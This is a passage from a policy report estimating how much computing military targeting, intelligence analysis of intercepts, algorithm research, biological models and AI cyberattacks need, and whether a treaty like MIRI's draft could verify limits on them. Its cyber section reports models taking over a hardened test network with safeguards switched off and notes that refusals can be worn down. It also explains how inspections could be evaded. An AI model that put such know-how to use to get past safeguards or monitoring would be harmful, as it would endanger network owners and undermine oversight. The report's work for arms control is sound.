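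Simulation can also use a lot of computing, but it does not have to. In 2023, researchers at the University of Zurich built a racing drone that beat three champion human pilots. They trained its control software in simulation in 50 minutes on one desktop computer.

| Job | FLOP | Time on one H100 | Compared with the 10^24 limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring model for 2.3 million people | 1.4 × 10^16 | 35 seconds | 1/70,000,000 |
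| Image detector | 9 × 10^18 | 6 hours | 1/110,000 |
| OpenVLA, starting from an existing model | 10^22 | 9 months | 1/100 |
| One month on Tesla's cluster | 7 × 10^25 | 5,600 years | 70 times |

The top two rows are estimates for systems like those armies use now, while the bottom two are civilian. Militaries rarely publish what they spend on training, so a secret programme on the scale of the last row is possible. Some of the more ambitious military tests seem to work without a large model on the drone. The Kyiv Independent describes one in which an expensive American reconnaissance drone photographed a car from every angle and sent the pictures to a cheap attack drone, which used its own camera and software to find the same car.

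Even a very large programme might not stand out. The draft treaty exempts self-driving vehicles, and a cluster used to train cars to recognise pedestrians and trucks could also train a weapon to recognise them.

### Limits on autonomous weapons

American policy defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. A Ukrainian guidance module doesn't meet that definition because the pilot selects the target. A developer could make it meet the definition without changing the chip, camera or detector, by having the software attack whichever object the detector labels "tank" with the highest confidence instead of waiting for the pilot to choose.

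The Bumblebee, a drone from former Google chief Eric Schmidt's company Swift Beat, can already work with or without a pilot, according to LB.ua's *Спинити розвиток вже неможливо. Куди йде автономність дронів* (2026). A ban on autonomous weapons might apply to it only when it works without a pilot.

DroneXL argues that the step from guidance to autonomous search is more than an engineering detail. For a careful military, it is a big step. Bondar says that Ukrainian software can tell a tank from a person but not a soldier from a civilian, partly because most of its training footage comes from cheap analogue cameras. Better cameras and more data would help, and more computing might too. A military that did not mind hitting the wrong people could do without these improvements. CSIS found no full autonomy on the battlefield at the time of its study, but that may have changed. LB.ua reports that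 a Russian Molniya drone killed three people at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026, and that analysis of the debris showed the drone had chosen the target itself.

With Lavender, the difference depends on how people use its scores. Officers told +972 Magazine that for junior militants they usually checked only that the target was a man, and that they lowered the score at which a person could be attacked on days without enough targets. The army denies that it uses AI to incriminate people and says that an analyst must independently examine every target. In a statement in the NZ Herald, it adds that its tools have "minimised collateral damage". The same computer could support either of these very different ways of fighting. A treaty on autonomous weapons might not cover Lavender, because a person approves each strike, even if only after a brief check.

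International talks have not yet reached the question of how to check such rules. States discuss autonomous weapons under the UN's Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, where any government can block a decision. Midway through the convention's review conference in November 2026, the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favour of a binding agreement, in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. According to Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028 gave way to progressively weaker wording in the last days, and on 21 November states agreed only to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". Russia had refused to accept the word "negotiate", and the phrase "prohibitions and restrictions" also disappeared. States left open whether the instrument would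 be binding.

None of the wordings Løvold quotes mentions verification, and the convention's existing protocols, which cover weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers, do not provide for inspections. Any inspections would have to cover software and military procedure. Inspectors could examine a drone's code and test how it behaves when the radio link fails, but a military could install different code afterwards. They could also ask for records of who approved each strike and how long approval took, but few armies would hand these over during a war.

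Wreckage may be the best evidence available to outsiders, as it was in Zaporizhzhia, but it is available only after an attack. It may also become harder to analyze. Ukrainian companies encrypt their drones' software so that Russia cannot copy it, and the same encryption would hinder an inspector.

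## Intelligence analysis at scale

An image detector does one narrow job, so a few dozen chips can search the video from a thousand drones. Intelligence agencies also want general language models that can translate intercepted messages and answer questions about them. These models can need far more computing power, which American agencies are already short of.

### The American spy agencies' request for chips

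In May 2026 the White House approved a secret $9 billion request for AI chips for the spy agencies, according to *White House approves $9B for spy agencies to catch up on AI* (2026), a New York Times report reprinted in The Philadelphia Inquirer. Congress still had to approve the money, but the administration was moving $800 million from other budgets to get some capacity sooner. The CIA, the National Security Agency (NSA) and others could not use the newest versions of ChatGPT on their classified networks. Those versions need Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips, and the agencies had not paid in time for data centres with enough power and liquid cooling to run them.

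The request is classified, and the figure comes from unnamed current and former officials. Ynet's *Not tanks or jets* reports that officials also gave the figure to The Information, a technology news site, but the two outlets may have spoken to the same people. A White House spokesman complained of "selectively sourced, unverified claims" but did not say the sum was wrong.

At New Carlisle's cost of $50,000 per H100-equivalent, $9 billion would buy about 180,000 H100-equivalents and $800 million about 16,000. Secure buildings cost more than ordinary ones, so the real totals might be half as large. Even then, the full $9 billion request would cover several thousand times as much computing as the sixteen H100s that a PLA laboratory wanted in 2025.

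The agencies' shortage is partly about the type of chip. Nvidia's standard Grace Blackwell rack links 72 processors and is about as fast as 180 H100s, so each agency could probably run a leading model on a few racks. The request would pay for roughly a thousand racks, which suggests officials expect very many users or a lot of automated reading.

Classified networks never connect to the internet, so an agency cannot borrow commercial chips in a crisis without risking its secrets. It has to own enough for its busiest days and leave some idle the rest of the time. OpenAI's head of global affairs, Lehane (2026), goes further in a letter to congressional leaders, calling for a "dedicated, ready supply" of chips and data centres and comparing it to the Strategic Petroleum Reserve. OpenAI would benefit because its models would run on the reserve. But if Congress agreed, the United States would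 deliberately hold surplus capacity for a lawful reason.

### The Pentagon's chatbot

The Pentagon's chatbot service has far more users than any intelligence system but may need much less computing. GenAI.mil opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini and added ChatGPT and Grok in August. More than 2 million people used it in a single week, according to an article published on 24 September (Graham, 2026, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*). Two days earlier, James Mazol, the deputy undersecretary, gave a conflicting figure, saying that 1.7 million of the department's 3 million personnel had ever used it. His figure was probably out of date, because the Pentagon was already giving it at the end of August (Fortune, 2026).

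By May, GenAI.mil had handled 57 million prompts from 1.3 million users, according to CDO Magazine's *Pentagon Expands GenAI.mil as AI Adoption Accelerates Across Military Operations* (2026). That averages about 350,000 prompts a day, or 44 per user over more than five months.

Google does not publish the size of its models, so this estimate uses DeepSeek-R1, which has 37 billion active parameters. At 2 FLOP per active parameter, each token takes 7.4 × 10^10 FLOP. An H100 running at 30% of its peak 8-bit speed can therefore process about 690 million tokens a day. If each prompt and its answer came to 5,000 tokens, including any attached documents, the whole service would have needed two or three H100s working around the clock. The real number would be higher because staff mostly work in the daytime and Gemini may be several times larger, but a few dozen chips would still have been enough.

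Agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, could change that quickly. Staff had created hundreds of thousands of them by June, according to the Department of War (2026). Mazol put the number of near-daily users at about half a million, according to *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'* (Harper, 2026). If each of these users had agents that processed a million tokens a day, the service would need about 720 H100s. The Pentagon also plans to put leading models on its secret and top-secret networks, each of which needs its own hardware. Cameron Stanley, the department's AI chief, told the same conference, "We don't have the capacity." He wants staff to use smaller models when those are good enough.

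### Israel's use of Microsoft's cloud

The best public evidence of an intelligence service using commercial AI on a large scale comes from Israel. *Israel's use of Microsoft and OpenAI raises questions* (Mednick, Burke and Biesecker, 2025), an Associated Press investigation, reports from internal company data that in March 2024 the Israeli military was using nearly 200 times as much of the two companies' AI technology as before the Hamas attack of October 2023. The military's data on Microsoft's servers doubled to more than 13.6 petabytes by July 2024. An Israeli intelligence officer said the army used Microsoft's cloud, Azure, to transcribe and translate phone calls, texts and audio messages gathered through mass surveillance.

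The Associated Press does not give the starting level for the 200-fold rise, so the figure does not show how much compute the army used. If the army had started with the equivalent of one chip, it would have ended up with 200. The military's total use of Microsoft's servers rose by only about two-thirds in the first two months of the war, so somebody watching that total would have seen a much smaller change.

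In August 2025 the Guardian, Local Call and +972 Magazine reported that some of the storage was for phone calls collected by Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence service. The unit used to keep the calls of tens of thousands of suspects on its own servers, but its commander wanted to keep everyone's. In +972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians*, sources described the goal as "a million calls an hour". By July 2025 Microsoft's servers in the Netherlands held about 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data, equivalent to some 200 million hours of audio. The investigation could not establish how much of it belonged to Unit 8200. Intelligence sources said that officers used the stored calls to plan air strikes in Gaza, while others said the project had prevented attacks on Israelis.

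A count of the chips in Israel would have missed any Dutch servers that processed these calls. The PLA rents computing within China, so a national count would include it.

Microsoft had said earlier in 2025 that it had no evidence of the Israeli army using Azure to harm people in Gaza. After the Guardian's report, it hired an outside law firm to look into the allegations. On 25 September its president told employees that the company had disabled some storage and AI services for a unit of the Israeli defence ministry (Smith, in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*). Microsoft relied on its own business records and did not look at the customer's data. The records showed that the ministry used storage in the Netherlands and AI services, which supported parts of the Guardian's account. They are hard to reconcile with the Israeli army's earlier statement that Microsoft "is not and has not been"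 storing or processing its data.

Ynet's *Microsoft cuts IDF access to cloud system over surveillance program, report says* reports that Unit 8200 had already moved the archive by then, soon after the story appeared and possibly to Amazon's cloud. It puts the archive's size at up to 8,000 terabytes. Microsoft finished its inquiry in June 2026 and promised tighter controls on its work for national security agencies (Davies and Abraham, 2026, *Microsoft announces it will expand human rights governance and accountability measures*).

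### How many chips it takes to read intercepts

Unit 8200's goal of a million calls an hour gives a rough idea of how much text a surveillance programme might produce. Kept up day and night, that rate would mean four or five calls a day for every resident of Gaza and the West Bank, so it is probably an upper limit. If a call lasts three minutes and produces 200 tokens a minute, the transcripts come to about 14 billion tokens a day. Transcribing the calls would take more computing than processing the transcripts. If one H100 can transcribe 200 hours of audio in an hour, keeping up with the calls would take 250 H100s, while processing all the transcripts with a model like R1 would take 21.

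The table shows what other volumes would require, assuming the same model and chip speed as in the chatbot example and New Carlisle's figures for power and cost.

| Tokens read per day | H100s | Power | Cost | Time until the total reaches 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 billion | 14 | 23 kW | $0.7 million | 3.7 years |
| 100 billion | 140 | 230 kW | $7 million | 4.5 months |
| 1 trillion | 1,400 | 2.3 MW | $72 million | 2 weeks |
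| 10 trillion | 14,000 | 23 MW | $720 million | 32 hours |
| 125 trillion | 180,000 | 290 MW | $9 billion | 2.6 hours |

An agency could process ten billion tokens, or about 75,000 books, every day on a cluster small enough to go undeclared under MIRI's draft treaty. If it processed a trillion tokens a day, equivalent to 10,000 tokens from each of 100 million people, it would do as much computing in two weeks as the smallest training run that the draft bans. The draft would permit this computing, which wouldn't change any of the model's parameters.

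Even 1,400 chips would not stand out from outside, because they would draw only 2.3 megawatts, and satellite searches become reliable at about 10. An agency using this model would reach 10 megawatts at roughly 4 trillion tokens a day. The $800 million that the administration was moving would pay for more capacity than that, but the agencies could spread the chips over several sites.

An agency that collects far less than a trillion tokens a day can still need to read a trillion a day, because analysts keep asking new questions about old material. At 200 tokens a minute, an archive of 200 million hours of calls would contain 2.4 trillion tokens. Reading all of it once would take 1,400 H100s about two and a half days and use 1.8 × 10^23 FLOP. If analysts had the model reread the whole archive for each new question, the sixth reading would take the total past 10^24 FLOP.

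A sensible agency would avoid most of that work, for example by having a model with 1 billion parameters read everything and pass the most interesting 1% to the large one. Processing a trillion tokens a day would then take about 53 H100s instead of 1,400. Unit 8200 already had a filter of this kind, called "noisy message", that rated Palestinians' text messages by how dangerous they seemed.

Other choices raise the number. Chips work much less efficiently when a model writes than when it reads, because the model produces its answer one token at a time. If it wrote one token for every ten it read, and the chips ran at only 3% of peak speed while writing, the agency would need about 2,900 H100s instead of 1,400. Even an outsider who knew that the agency read a trillion tokens a day could therefore be wrong by a factor of 50 about how many chips it needed.

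The last row of the table suggests that the American agencies plan something more ambitious than reading intercepts with a model of this size. The 125 trillion tokens a day amount to about 15,000 for every person on Earth. If the agencies used a model ten times larger, with agents that went over each document ten times, the same chips could process only 1.25 trillion tokens of new material a day. Nobody outside the government knows which the agencies plan to do, and they probably want some of the chips for other work, such as finding weaknesses in software.

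Military and intelligence agencies need only modest computing to run a chatbot or process a well-filtered stream of messages. That is no longer true if an agency wants its best model to read everything it collects, and the price of chips will probably determine how many agencies try.

### Why a classified cluster is hard to clear

Suppose a rival discovers a classified cluster of 180,000 H100-equivalents in a country that has signed an agreement like MIRI's. On the MIRI draft's assumptions, the cluster could complete a 10^24 FLOP training run in about an hour and a half, or a 10^26 FLOP run in a week. The owner says truthfully that the cluster only runs existing models on intelligence data, and the rival asks for proof.

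Inspectors could clear a commercial data centre by repeating a random sample of its logged work. To have a 95% chance of catching a 10^24 run in a year's log from this cluster, they would need about 17,000 samples of one chip-hour each, or about 170 for a 10^26 run. But at the rate used in the table, one chip-hour covers 29 million tokens, so even 170 samples could contain nearly 5 billion tokens of intercepted messages. The rival would learn from these whose communications the agency can read, and those people would change their phones or codes. The model's instructions would also reveal what the agency was looking for. Scher and Thiergart's proposal for computers that both sides trust is meant to keep such material from the inspectors, but intelligence services would be among the last to rely on it.

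Even a less intrusive record, such as a log of how busy the chips were, might reveal a coming military operation by showing a jump in use, much as the Israeli army's AI use jumped after October 2023. The agency would also have to let foreign officials into the building. American policy is moving away from such access. A June 2026 presidential directive told agencies to guard leading models and their data centres against foreign adversaries (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI*).

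Honest and cheating governments would therefore both probably refuse. If 80% of honest owners and 90% of cheating ones refuse, the likelihood ratio is only 1.1, and a refusal raises a rival's suspicion of cheating from 10% to 11%. The rival's officials may still find a secret building full of chips much more alarming than that small increase justifies. Such a building would also be one of the best places for a government to hide a banned run.

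The Chemical Weapons Convention lets a state under inspection cover sensitive equipment and log off its computers while inspectors look for chemicals. This compromise works because the secrets and the suspected violation are usually in different places. In an AI data centre, both are in the computers.

Microsoft's experience suggests how much outside records can reveal. The company owned the buildings and sold the services, yet it could confirm only parts of the Guardian's story without opening any files. Its president acknowledged that the Guardian's sources had information the company could not see because of its privacy commitments. Billing records were useful once someone had made a specific allegation, but Microsoft had not detected the problem from them beforehand, and a rival government would not have access to them.

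Restricting the network between groups of chips is more promising, because nobody would have to read the data. However, a single isolated Grace Blackwell rack could finish a 10^24 FLOP run in about 65 days. It would need almost 18 years for 10^26, so the restriction would work only for a higher limit. The agency would also fear that a foreign device on its network was spying on it, and the inspectors would fear that one the agency had built was rigged.

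Negotiators could instead allow each state a fixed number of uninspected chips. If the limit on training were 10^26 FLOP, a state could have about 3,200 H100s without being able to reach it within a year. Those chips could process more than 2 trillion tokens a day. Under MIRI's limit of 10^24 FLOP, the allowance would fall to 32 chips. They could process transcripts of Unit 8200's million calls an hour but could not transcribe the calls, and few intelligence services would accept so small an allowance. Even 3,200 chips might not satisfy the United States, whose agencies have asked for enough money to buy more than fifty times as many.

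## Algorithm research, biological design and cyberattacks

Under MIRI's draft, anyone could keep up to sixteen H100s undeclared. That is too few for large-scale intelligence analysis but plenty for some other work that governments might want to forbid. Researchers can test many new training methods on fewer than sixteen, and biologists could train some well-known models on that number. An AI system recently took over a well-secured test network using less than $200 worth of computing.

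### Why the MIRI draft bans algorithm research

A limit on training compute becomes less useful as people learn to train more capable models with the same number of operations. Scher and colleagues would therefore also ban research into better algorithms, although they call restricting research "normally a bad idea".

Gradual progress in algorithms would keep shrinking the clusters that inspectors have to find, but a sudden jump might give no warning. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut the operations needed for a given result by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of ordinary progress. They also worry that somebody will find an alternative that needs far less computing than deep learning, the training of large neural networks on which all the leading models depend. People learn from much less data than current models do, which suggests to them that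 much more efficient methods exist.

The ban covers better ways to train general-purpose models, ways to train them across scattered sites or while staying under the compute limits, and the design and manufacture of better AI chips. A division of the treaty's technical body would decide which topics to prohibit and which to allow under monitoring. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery or robots for specific tasks, would stay legal if it did not advance general abilities.

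That boundary will sometimes be hard to draw. "Attention Is All You Need", the 2017 Google paper that introduced the transformer, presented it mainly as a better method for machine translation, and an official applying these rules at the time might well have allowed the work as an application.

### Interviews, auditors and informants

Because a few servers may be enough for this research, the draft relies mainly on watching people. American and Chinese officials would interview researchers who used to work on banned topics or now work on related ones, keep track of where they work, and place auditors in high-risk organisations. Informants would get protection from retaliation and could claim asylum abroad. Inspectors who supervise permitted training runs would also look for unfamiliar methods, since these would suggest banned research.

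Scher and colleagues think this may be feasible because few people can do the work. Six leading developers list a total of 2,708 contributors to their models, and Scher and colleagues estimate 5,000 once other companies are included. Probably only hundreds of people are critical to frontier development. They quote the head of an Amazon AI laboratory, who would trust fewer than 150 people with a giant computing budget. But about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and millions have some technical knowledge of AI. The smaller figures are for people who could build a leading model. Testing an idea on eight chips does not require that experience, so the number of people who could break the research ban is probably closer to 70,000 than to 150.

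Baker and colleagues limit their verification proposals to work on thousands of chips over several months. They describe interviews and whistleblower programmes as simple and well precedented, but say it is unclear how effective either is, because that depends on the number of accomplices, their loyalty and their ability to lie.

Two provisions of the draft would also make violations harder to find. A researcher's own government may oversee the interviews to prevent misconduct, but a researcher would find it difficult to admit in front of officials that their government had ordered the work. A challenge inspection of a suspected site needs consensus in an executive council whose first members are the United States and China, so on that wording either could block an inspection of its own laboratories. Scher and colleagues expect a determined intelligence service to notice large research efforts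 but accept that a small effort might involve only a few people and ordinary hardware.

### How much computing experiments need

Important methods can come from small experiments, as the original transformer did. The Google team trained its largest version for three and a half days on eight chips, using about 2.3 × 10^19 FLOP by the team's estimate. A single H100 at 40% of its peak speed could repeat that in 16 hours.

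*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) lists 36 improvements to pre-training that the developers of Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 used, and estimates how much compute went into developing each one. A limit of eight H100s could still have allowed half of them, and so could a cap on total operations at the level used to train GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model. That level is on the order of 10^21 FLOP, below the 10^22 at which the draft starts to require permission.

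Barnett concludes that compute limits alone would probably not slow algorithmic progress dramatically, which supports the case for the research ban he helped to draft. But he finds that the compute needed to develop new algorithms is growing, and that it doubled each year among innovations that used significant resources. His list of innovations covers only pre-training, so it leaves out newer methods for improving models' reasoning.

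A violator with few chips might also be unable to tell which of its many promising ideas work. According to *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, methods whose advantage grows with scale may look modest in small tests, so developers have to commit a lot of compute before they can tell which ones matter. However, the paper's own experiments suggest that small tests are more informative than this, because they showed the transformer's lead over the LSTM widening in runs that an H100 could finish in under two minutes. A researcher who compares results at several small sizes can sometimes see that a gap is growing, but not how long it will keep growing.

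*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) raises the possibility that past research also favoured methods suited to large runs because developers expected to use them there. If so, researchers who had only small clusters might look for methods that work well on small clusters, and find them. There is little evidence either way, since the leading companies have kept expanding their computing power. But a treaty that limited large runs could steer violators towards the kind of research that is hardest to detect.

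Leading AI companies spend heavily on computing for experiments. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, and that only a minority of this went to the final training runs of released models. At $2.50 per chip-hour, $5 billion would rent about 230,000 H100s for a year. A company in a race pays to test many ideas at once, some of them at close to full size, so its budget is a poor guide to the minimum a patient violator would need. But this spending does suggest that a state with only a few dozen chips would fall behind one that could experiment freely.

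### AI models that choose the experiments

The draft's plan for verifying the research ban assumes that skilled people are scarce. This scarcity may not last, because AI models are becoming good at the same work. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) gave 20 models eight open-ended research problems in areas such as selecting training data and fine-tuning. Each model decided which experiments to run and interpreted the results, while a second model, the same in every attempt, wrote the code and ran it on a single H100. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours of chip time over five days. Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts who had recently worked at organisations including OpenAI and Google DeepMind. At least two experts tried each problem under the same rules, and the best human attempt at each was the benchmark for the models.

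Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 used experimental compute 2.3 times as efficiently as that standard, with a 95% interval of 1.15 to 4.37. At that ratio, a model needs about 17 hours of chip time to match what an expert achieves in 40. The leading models' efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025, but the quality of their final results has doubled only about every 15 months.

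Forty hours on an H100 comes to about 6 × 10^19 FLOP. Sixteen H100s would be enough for about 3,500 such attempts a year.

Success at this scale may not carry over to developing leading models. Jaffe and Sherburn note that frontier research uses far more computing, and that their problems came with a quick, reliable score, which real research often lacks. When they hid the scoring method on four of the problems, the efficiency of an earlier model, Claude Opus 5.0, fell by about half, though with so few problems the drop could be chance. The strongest human experts were also better than the models at judging whether a small improvement was real. These experts measured how much results varied between identical runs, which the models rarely did.

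Jaffe and Sherburn classified 540 of the models' submissions and found none with a component that was new to the literature. They found none in the human submissions either, so 40 hours on one chip may be too little time and compute for invention. Barnett's list suggests that developers can also make a lot of progress by accumulating smaller improvements.

The costs may matter more for a treaty than the scores do. A human attempt cost $9,123 on average, nearly all of it for labor, since 40 hours on an H100 cost $100. An attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282, including the fees for running the models. A state could therefore use a modest amount of extra computing to replace some of the researchers whom inspectors would want to interview.

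Scher and colleagues anticipated this problem but wrote that the models of August 2025 did not obviously seem capable of substantially advancing such research. They also wrote that checking what people do with a finished model would be much harder than checking whether somebody is training a new one. If their draft took effect today, people could keep using existing models, including some that can plan small experiments more efficiently than the experts in this test.

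A shortage of skilled people has been the main bottleneck in small-scale algorithm research, and access to a strong model is starting to relieve it. Chips become the bottleneck when a developer needs to confirm that a method still works in a large run.

### Protein and genome models

Biological models learn from protein or DNA sequences much as language models learn from text. Scientists use them to predict protein shapes and develop medicines. Governments worry that somebody could also use them to help make a more dangerous pathogen.

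Even the largest of these models with published figures took far less computing to train than the leading language models. The table uses Epoch AI's estimates for Grok 4 and Google DeepMind's two AlphaFold models, and the developer's own figure for ESM3. For Evo 2, which has 40 billion parameters and was trained on 9.3 trillion DNA bases, it estimates computing at 6 operations per parameter per token. The times assume 16-bit arithmetic and chips running at 40% of their peak speed.

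| Model or limit | Subject | FLOP | Time on sixteen H100s | Compared with Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 2 (2021) | Protein shapes | 3 × 10^21 | 5 days | 1/170,000 |
| AlphaFold 3 (2024) | Proteins and the molecules they bind | 4 × 10^22 | 10 weeks | 1/12,500 |
| US reporting limit of 2023 | Biological sequences | 10^23 | 6 months | 1/5,000 |
| ESM3 (2024) | Proteins | 1.1 × 10^24 | 5 years | 1/450 |
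| Evo 2 (2025) | Genomes | 2.2 × 10^24 | 11 years | 1/230 |
| Grok 4 (2025) | General language | 5 × 10^26 | 2,500 years | 1 |

Real runs might take longer, because some biological networks use chips less efficiently than language models. But a state could train a model like AlphaFold 3 on hardware that MIRI's draft would not require it to declare, though the run itself would need permission. ESM3 and Evo 2 are just above the threshold at which the draft bans training runs, so a similar project would need an exemption, which the draft allows for uses such as medical technology.

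The United States briefly had a separate reporting threshold for biological models. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 told developers to report to the government any model that took more than 10^26 operations to train. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, the threshold was 10^23. Epoch AI found a few months later that a Chinese protein model, xTrimoPGLM-100B, had already used about six times that many.

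The same order required owners to report any cluster capable of more than 10^20 operations a second, the capacity of about 100,000 H100s. A cluster a hundredth that size could reach the biological limit in three days, so the rule on clusters would not have revealed such a run, and the government would have had to rely on developers to report it. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, which ended both reporting requirements.

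Compute is also only a rough guide to how dangerous a biological model is, because the danger depends heavily on the training data. The Arc Institute, the Californian research organisation that led the work on Evo 2, excluded viruses that infect humans, other animals and plants from the model's training data. Evo 2, the largest biological model in the table, is therefore weak in the area that worries governments most, and a smaller model trained on different data could be a greater concern. For this reason, some biosecurity researchers propose restricting access to the most sensitive data.

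A design also has to work outside the computer, which takes laboratories and experienced staff. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money and trained scientists in the early 1990s, but its attempts to make biological weapons failed. General-purpose models might make up for some missing expertise. In May 2025 Anthropic added stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model would help people with basic technical training make biological weapons.

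A state needs that help less. The Soviet Union joined the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspections, and then ran a secret weapons programme that employed tens of thousands of people, many of them at supposedly civilian institutes. Western governments had suspicions but learned how large it was only after Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior scientist, defected to Britain in 1989. A programme of that size stayed largely hidden until then, so a few added servers would be unlikely to expose a modern one.

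The main bottlenecks in biological design are therefore data and people with laboratory skills. Access to a strong general model matters most to groups that lack such people. A shortage of chips would hold back very few states.

### Cheap cyberattacks and expensive models

A state needs little hardware of its own to use AI for cyberattacks if somebody else has trained the model. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests how well models can attack simulated company networks, called cyber ranges. In April 2026 it reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete a small, weakly defended range. By December, two OpenAI models had solved the hardest range the institute had built, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). That range had stronger security, and its designers had not planted a way in.

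GPT-6.2 Astra took over the network in all 12 of its runs. The median run lasted 15.4 hours and cost $168, and the fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). The earlier GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, at a median cost of $429, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The institute had spent five months building and securing the network, and its chief executive wrote that they had expected it to hold much longer.

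The conditions favoured the models. AISI had switched off the safeguards that make them refuse such requests, nobody was defending the network during the attacks, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than AISI had intended. Security staff at a real company might notice an intruder during those 15 hours. The test does not show that breaking into a bank would cost only $168, but even a hundred times as much work would cost less than $17,000.

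At $2.50 per chip-hour, $168 would rent one H100 for 67 hours, enough for about 10^20 FLOP. The real amount may be lower, since OpenAI's prices presumably cover more than chips. Training GPT-6 Astra took about 8 × 10^26 FLOP, by the rough estimate given earlier. If GPT-6.2 Astra depends on a similar amount of training, that training used as much computing as about eight million of these attacks. An attacker could target 10,000 such networks in a year with the equivalent of 77 H100s, whereas OpenAI used more than 100,000 chips to train GPT-6 Astra. An attacker running a private copy might need more chips than this, because even a single attack needs enough memory to hold the whole model.

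The models worked without human help, so attackers depend less on skilled hackers than they once did. They mainly need a strong model that won't refuse. OpenAI's *path to astra* reports that Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden requests in tests designed to get around its safeguards, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also applies stricter rules to accounts it considers risky. A persistent attacker would probably get through eventually, but each attempt would give the company another chance to notice. A government with a leading developer on its territory has the easier option of asking for a version without safeguards, like the one the British institute received.

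Other governments could download an open model, which no company can monitor or withdraw. According to The Decoder's *open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*, GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Zhipu performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.5 on the weakly defended network. Open models were about seven months behind the leading closed ones on that test. They can also be much cheaper to use. A test of 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. At the speed assumed earlier for the Pentagon's chatbot, one H100 running a model the size of DeepSeek-R1 could process that many tokens in about three and a half hours.

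If the seven-month gap persisted, anyone could download a model with GPT-6.2 Astra's abilities by about the middle of 2027. AISI warns against assuming that the gap will persist. It found that open models had been catching up since 2025, when they were 6 to 10 months behind, but says this trend does not predict whether they will match the larger jumps that began with Mythos Preview.

MIRI's draft would not restrict these attacks, because they only involve running a model. Its limit on training could prevent developers from building models more capable of such attacks, but people could continue to use GPT-6.2 Astra. A separate ban on AI cyberattacks would have to rely on controlling the strongest models and on evidence from the victims' networks.

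## What capacity reveals about each kind of violation

The table compares the activities examined so far, which need anything from one chip to tens of thousands. Its fourth column covers only work at a separate, undeclared site, because outsiders would not notice any of these activities inside a large data centre that the state had already declared.

| Activity | Compute needed | Smallest workable cluster | Would outsiders notice a site that size? | What surplus capacity suggests | What its absence suggests |
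|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training run of 10^26 to 10^27 FLOP | 10^26 to 10^27 FLOP | 3,200 to 32,000 H100s for a year | Doubtful at the low end, likely at the high end unless the state hides it | Possibly a banned run, if few honest states have a surplus | Probably no such run, unless it displaced declared work |
| Training run at MIRI's limit | 10^24 FLOP | 16 H100s for two years | No | Almost nothing | Almost nothing |
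| Fine-tuning a model for a military staff | 4 × 10^19 FLOP | 1 to 16 H100s | No | Nothing | Nothing |
| Targeting software and drone guidance | Up to about 10^19 FLOP to train | One H100 to train, about 40 to search 1,000 video feeds | No | Nothing | Nothing |
| Intelligence analysis | 10^24 FLOP every two weeks at a trillion tokens a day | 14 H100s for filtered messages, 1,400 for a trillion tokens a day | Only a much larger programme | A lawful secret use, as easily as a banned run | No very large programme |
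| Algorithm research | 10^19 to 10^21 FLOP | 1 to 16 H100s | No | Almost nothing | Nothing |
| Biological design | 3 × 10^21 to 2 × 10^24 FLOP | 16 H100s for between 5 days and 11 years | No | Almost nothing | Nothing |
| Cyberattacks with an existing model | About 10^20 FLOP per network | A few servers | No | Nothing | Nothing |

MIRI's draft treaty would ban the training runs and the algorithm research, and require permission or an exemption for the larger biological models. The other activities would be violations only if states agreed separately to restrict them.

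### The odds in a worked example

Nobody has measured how often violators and compliant states have surplus capacity, so all the numbers in this example are invented.

Suppose an analyst starts with a 5% chance that a state is breaking a treaty, or odds of 1 to 19. Assume that a large banned run would give 80% of violators a visible surplus of compute, and that 10% of compliant states have one anyway. Seeing a surplus multiplies the odds by 8 (80% / 10%), which makes them 8 to 19 and raises the chance of a violation to about 30%. Seeing no surplus multiplies the odds by 0.22 (20% / 90%) and lowers the chance to about 1%.

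If the violation needs only a few servers, an analyst learns almost nothing from checking for a surplus. Perhaps 12% of violators show one, since a government with a secret programme may buy a little extra hardware. Seeing a surplus then multiplies the odds of a violation by 1.2 and raises the chance from 5% to 5.9%, while seeing none lowers it to 4.9%.

Even when the suspected violation is a large run, a state with a surplus still has a 70% chance of being innocent. A 30% chance of guilt justifies asking questions but not imposing sanctions. Baker and colleagues suggest responding to ambiguous findings in steps, first requesting clarification, then opening a focused investigation, then making more intrusive checks. In extreme cases, inspectors could demand that the state switch off the suspect chips while they investigate. Governments may be less patient. In *Trust, but P(verify)* (2026),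 Panda and James McKeon warn that officials find it hard to put the worst case out of their minds when a technology is very dangerous.

Compliant states may have spare chips because of prestige projects or speculative building, and a civilian building boom would make spare chips common. The table shows how a boom would affect the evidence for a large run, assuming it creates spare capacity in violating states as often as in compliant ones.

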